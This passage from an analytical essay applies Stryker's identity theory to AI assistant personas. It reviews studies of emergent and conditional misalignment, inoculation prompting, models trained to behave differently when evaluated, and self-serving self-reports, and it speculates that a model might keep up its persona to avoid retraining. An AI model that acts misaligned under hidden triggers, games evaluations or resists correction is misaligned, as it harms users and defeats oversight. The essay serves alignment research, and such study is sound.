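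The best evidence that the assistant persona has such an advantage comes from the Paul example. Claude returned when the instruction disappeared, even though the conversation still contained a good deal about Paul. *ContextEcho* also found large differences between models given the same session, but those differences concern manner, and the researchers did not check whether the models that drifted most after coding also drift most when a user is upset.

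Another of Lu and colleagues' conversations seems to support a stable ranking but is harder to interpret. They told Qwen to play an information broker who helps people trade on inside information. Questions about the broker's background moved the model further from the assistant persona, while requests for explanations moved it back. After enough requests for explanations, Qwen was in its normal range again, and in half of the runs it refused a request about obtaining a fake passport. Qwen may have returned to a default persona, but requests for explanations call for an assistant, so context alone would predict the same result.

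Qwen's default position also varies with the language, so a lasting tendency that context can overcome seems too simple a description of a multilingual model. The tendency may be stable only within one language and one prompt layout. People similarly differ in whether an identity is always on their minds or needs a reminder, but changing the layout of a page would hardly change which identity a person acts on.

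The simplest test would be to continue conversations about coding, grief and AI consciousness with the same dozen remarks about the weather. Readers who had not seen the earlier conversation would then judge which persona wrote each reply. If the model had a stable ranking of personas, the share of replies written as the assistant should return to about the same level in all three conversations. If that share stayed low long after the user had changed the subject from grief, the earlier context would have more than a brief effect on the ranking.

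## Does a language model have anything like commitment?

A language model has nothing that fully matches commitment, which Stryker defines by what a person would lose by giving up an identity. Nobody has shown that a model loses anything when it stops writing as the assistant. Its training in the assistant role, the layout of a chat, and continuing contact with users through stored memory each resemble part of commitment, but none of them involves such a loss.

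No published study appears to test Stryker's sequence on a language model. *Identity-Driven Hierarchical Role-Playing Agents* (2024) cites his 1968 article but concerns agents that play characters. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) divides behavior into a stable level, a response to the situation, and noise, and adds a term for an identity that the context activates. It draws on personality psychology and economics, and its formula has no separate term for relationships. Any comparison between commitment and what happens in a model must therefore be inferred from research with other aims.

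### Practice in the assistant role

Post-training might correspond to interactional commitment, with each training conversation counting as a tie. Ties in several networks should make a person's identity more salient. By analogy, more numerous and varied training conversations should make the assistant persona more salient.

This prediction is nearly circular because post-training directly raises the probability that a model writes as the assistant, which is what salience means here. For a person, having forty colleagues and talking about work at parties are separate facts, so a study could find one without the other. Post-training is more like practicing a role than having relationships that depend on it.

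The training conversations are also over by the time anyone uses the model. They remain only as changes to its parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, and those changes stay in place whichever persona it writes as.

### When narrow training changes the whole character

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a little contrary training can displace the assistant persona, which suggests that practice in the role does not protect the persona as relationships protect an identity. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, by training it further on 6,000 programming requests, each followed by code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result known as emergent misalignment.

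*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced this result and extended it to models trained on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. The paper tested the models on 44 prompts. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on good advice did not have this effect.

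The assistant persona also seemed easy to restore. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 percent, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced them to 0.5 percent. The persona seems to have a lasting advantage, since restoring it took far fewer examples than the 6,000 used to displace it.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, give a reason to doubt this. They trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The models could pass the usual tests but still gave malicious answers when a prompt contained cues related to code. The same happened when they mixed insecure code with helpful conversations in one training set. The table shows how often these models gave misaligned answers to ordinary prompts and to prompts that told them to format the answer as Python code.

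| Model | Insecure code in training | Ordinary prompt | Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas". In Stryker's terms, such a persona could have low salience across situations but still be quite likely to appear in one of them, much as Dana mostly acts as a runner but spends her free Saturdays as a parent. The 120 examples may have restored the assistant persona only in the situations that Wang and colleagues tested.

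Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. If more training in the assistant's usual conduct protected the persona, this version should have changed more easily, but it became misaligned to a similar degree as the safety-trained version. However, when they trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding bad answers, the version without safety training changed substantially more. Both comparisons vary only one part of post-training, since even the versions without safety training had learned to answer as helpful assistants.

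### Another persona or a changed assistant?

Emergent misalignment could mean that another persona now ranks above the assistant in the salience hierarchy, or that the assistant's own character has become worse. Only the first would be a change in salience.

Some evidence points to another persona. Before the new training, o3-mini's written reasoning often referred to its role as ChatGPT. Afterward, it sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or to "AntiGPT". Wang and colleagues also found an internal feature that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned versions less misaligned.

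*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 percent of the time, compared with at most 0.42 percent after training on good advice. Features related to role-play became more active, while those related to being an assistant became less active. In the Llama model trained on harmful medical advice, strengthening a feature for claims to be an assistant cut misaligned answers from 22.9 to 1.7 percent.

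We would expect that last result if the assistant role had lost rank and then regained it. But when Vetter and colleagues strengthened a feature for harmful personas in Gemma 3 27B, the model still wrote as an assistant, though a cruel one, and called itself a "harmful assistant".

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the further possibility that fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model worse at keeping personas apart. After this fine-tuning, a model's activations for different persona prompts varied along fewer directions than before. If its personas have partly merged, it makes less sense to ask which ranks first.

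Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's activations on the test prompts before narrow training could help predict how aligned its answers to those prompts would be afterward. The bad examples seem to act partly on differences that already exist, though this doesn't show that those differences form a ranking of personas.

### Asking for the bad conduct

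Training on the same bad answers has much less effect on the model's general character if the training prompt includes an instruction to give them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example and left it out when they tested the model. They used three kinds of training data: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and strange tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction greatly reduced emergent misalignment from all three, though the models still learned the narrow behavior.

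With insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors worked, but a similar one that mentioned only writing code did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that a suitable instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

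We therefore can't measure how much training conversations strengthen a persona by counting them. Stryker's theory offers a loose parallel, although neither group of researchers draws it. An actor who plays a murderer for a year may meet hundreds of people through the part, but they know him as an actor, so those relationships don't commit him to being a murderer. Similarly, a malicious answer that a user requested can count as something the helpful assistant did.

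The protection is incomplete, however. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts similar in form to the training instruction could bring the misalignment back, even if their meaning was the opposite. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts bring back more of the behavior when they produce activations closer to those from the training instruction. Tan and colleagues studied only training on sample answers, not training by reward.

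### Learning a character from statements

A model can also acquire a persona's traits from written descriptions, without training on example conversations. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents claiming that it adds certain notes to its Python code only when it is being evaluated. After this training, the model added the notes when told in a prompt that it was being evaluated.

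These results make training conversations look even less like relationships. Stryker thought an identity required placement by other people. The statements about Pangolin resemble that placement, but the training can work without anyone interacting with the model as Pangolin.

The Pangolin experiment does not show that statements make a persona more salient, because the prompt specified which persona the model should write as. A test of salience would have to leave that choice open and measure whether the statements make the model write as Pangolin more often.

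### The chat format

In every conversation, the chat format marks some lines as the user's and cues the model to write the next ones as the assistant. The assistant role resembles a social position, because an assistant needs a user much as a teacher needs students.

But the format is part of the situation, like Marta's uniform and ambulance, which lead people to expect a paramedic. She doesn't lose a relationship each time she takes the uniform off. Claude likewise dropped the role without any apparent loss when the request for a cat poem came without the usual markers.

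The format of the training data could still help determine whether training changes the assistant. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind misalignment, and many of the documents they found were about villains and domination. They turned some of these into pairs of a user prompt and an answer. When the answers kept the human author's text, training on the pairs made at most 4.6 percent of the model's responses misaligned, and about a third of all responses were incoherent at that point. When another model wrote new pairs based on the same documents, misaligned responses reached 10.4 percent, with less than 10 percent incoherent.

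They suggest that such training may attach a character from pre-training to the assistant role. This is plausible, but the chat layout cannot explain the difference, because the human-written text also followed a user's prompt. The newly written answers may have worked better because they replied to the prompt more directly, or because a model had written them.

### Continuing ties with users

Memory comes closest to Stryker's idea of commitment because it involves actual people. Suppose a woman uses the same assistant every day for a year, and the software keeps notes on her job, her illness and her sister. She treats it as an assistant and may become attached to it. On her side, the relationship has the regular contact found in interactional commitment and may have the emotional attachment found in affective commitment.

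Perrier and Bennett point out that a language model keeps no lasting state between calls, so any continuity has to come from the software around it. Their later paper, *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026), distinguishes stored information from active information. A note about the woman's sister can affect an answer only if the software makes it available to the model at that moment, whereas a climber's friendships can affect what she does even on a day when nobody mentions them.

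The relationship may not depend on the assistant persona either. Another persona could use the same notes, and the woman might like it better. If she stopped using the software, she and the company might both lose something, while the model would go on answering other people as before.

Models do show something like attachment to an identity. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which prompts gave a version of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash either their real names or another model's. The models favored whichever identity the prompt gave them. This is closer to Jackson's commitment, a feeling about the identity itself, than to attachment to other people. The attachment is also very shallow if one sentence can redirect it.

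### Who would lose something?

Nobody has shown that training by reward gives a model something it values and could lose, as a man who neglects his golfing friends loses them and may miss them. Developers give lower scores to answers that depart from the assistant's role, but a low score only determines how training changes the parameters, which makes the model less likely to give that answer again.

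Treating the model as the person and its personas as the identities creates a deeper problem. Marks and colleagues think it reasonable to attribute preferences to the assistant character, and predict, for example, that Claude would prefer not to be retrained to comply with harmful requests. But that preference belongs to the character, so it affects what the model writes when writing as Claude and does not explain why the model writes as Claude rather than as another character. In Stryker's theory, the person who has the identities would lose the relationships tied to them, so the prospect of that loss can affect which identity the person acts on.

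On the shoggoth view, in which the model has aims of its own behind the character, the model could lose something by leaving the role. For example, a model that wanted to avoid retraining might keep up the assistant persona for that reason. This would be more like keeping a job for the salary than keeping it for the friends one has there.

### Stated values and conduct

A model can describe itself as one character and behave as another. Perrier and Bennett distinguish the narrative an agent gives about itself from the functional commitments that guide its actions. By "commitments" they mean things like goals and rules, not relationships. Their distinction resembles the one between prominence and salience.

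Perrier and Bennett give the example of an agent whose name is active at one step, its role at the next, and a rule it must follow at a third. Every part of its identity appears over the three steps, so it might correctly answer separate questions about each part. But the three parts are never active together, so its full identity never guides an action. Perrier and Bennett propose measuring both the share of periods in which every part appears at some step and the share in which all parts appear at the same step. The example would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

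Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how well models' descriptions of themselves match their behavior. They used nine evaluations and nine models, running three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. One evaluation measured how often a model gave up correct answers to questions on different academic subjects when a user objected. The researchers compared these rates with several kinds of prediction.

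| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behavior |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, framed as a conflict between its stated values | 0.09 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model on capable AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.35 |
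| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

The models' estimates reflected some knowledge of how AI assistants behave, but little that was specific to each model. Their estimates of harmful behavior were also 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, a self-favoring bias similar to that of churchgoers who overreport attendance.

The parallel with prominence is weaker than it looks. Asking a model how often it would give in to a user resembles the standard survey questions about salience, because both involve predicting one's own behavior. The low correlations therefore mainly show that self-reports are a poor way to measure salience in models. The version about conflicting values is closer to prominence, but it still doesn't measure how much being an assistant matters to the model.

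When people say what matters to them, they are at least talking about themselves. If a model's answers describe AI assistants in general, the model may not have a prominence ranking of its own to compare with its behavior.

### A test that separates number from depth

To test whether anything in training works like commitment, researchers would have to vary relationships without also varying practice in the role. They could do this by training a model only on what the users write. The model would still process the persona's answers as context, but would get no direct practice in producing them. Vetter and colleagues did the reverse, calculating the training signal only from the assistant's lines.

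The test could run as follows:

1. Train a base model to write as two characters, a librarian called Mira and a gardener called Jonas, until it answers open prompts as each about equally often.
2. Make four copies, and train each on the users' lines from 2,000 further conversations with Mira, all of similar length.
3. Vary the number of relationships, so that the conversations come from 20 users in two copies and from 500 in the other two.
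4. Vary depth separately. In the deep version, users confide in Mira, refer to earlier conversations and say what she means to them. In the shallow version, they ask for books.
5. Give each copy 1,000 open prompts that name neither character, and have readers who don't know its training judge who wrote each answer.

The table shows how often each copy might answer as Mira under three hypotheses. The percentages are invented.

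| Users | Conversations | Only number matters | Only depth matters | Only the amount of text matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Shallow | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 500 | Shallow | 73% | 50% | 60% |
| 20 | Deep | 50% | 73% | 60% |
| 500 | Deep | 73% | 73% | 60% |

With 1,000 prompts, each percentage would have a margin of error of about three points. But two copies with the same kind of training can differ by chance, so researchers should train several copies of each version, as Dubiński and colleagues did. They should also run the whole test with Jonas in Mira's place, in case a librarian suits more of the prompts.

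A further comparison could test whether it matters that a change of persona would end relationships. Jonas would replace Mira halfway through some conversations. In one version the users would then say goodbye and never return, and in the other they would carry on as before. The relationships would depend on Mira only in the first version. If commitment has an equivalent in training, the model should write as Mira more often on open prompts after training on the first version than after training on the second. If the two versions had the same effect, the number and depth of the relationships might still matter, but not because a change of persona would end them.
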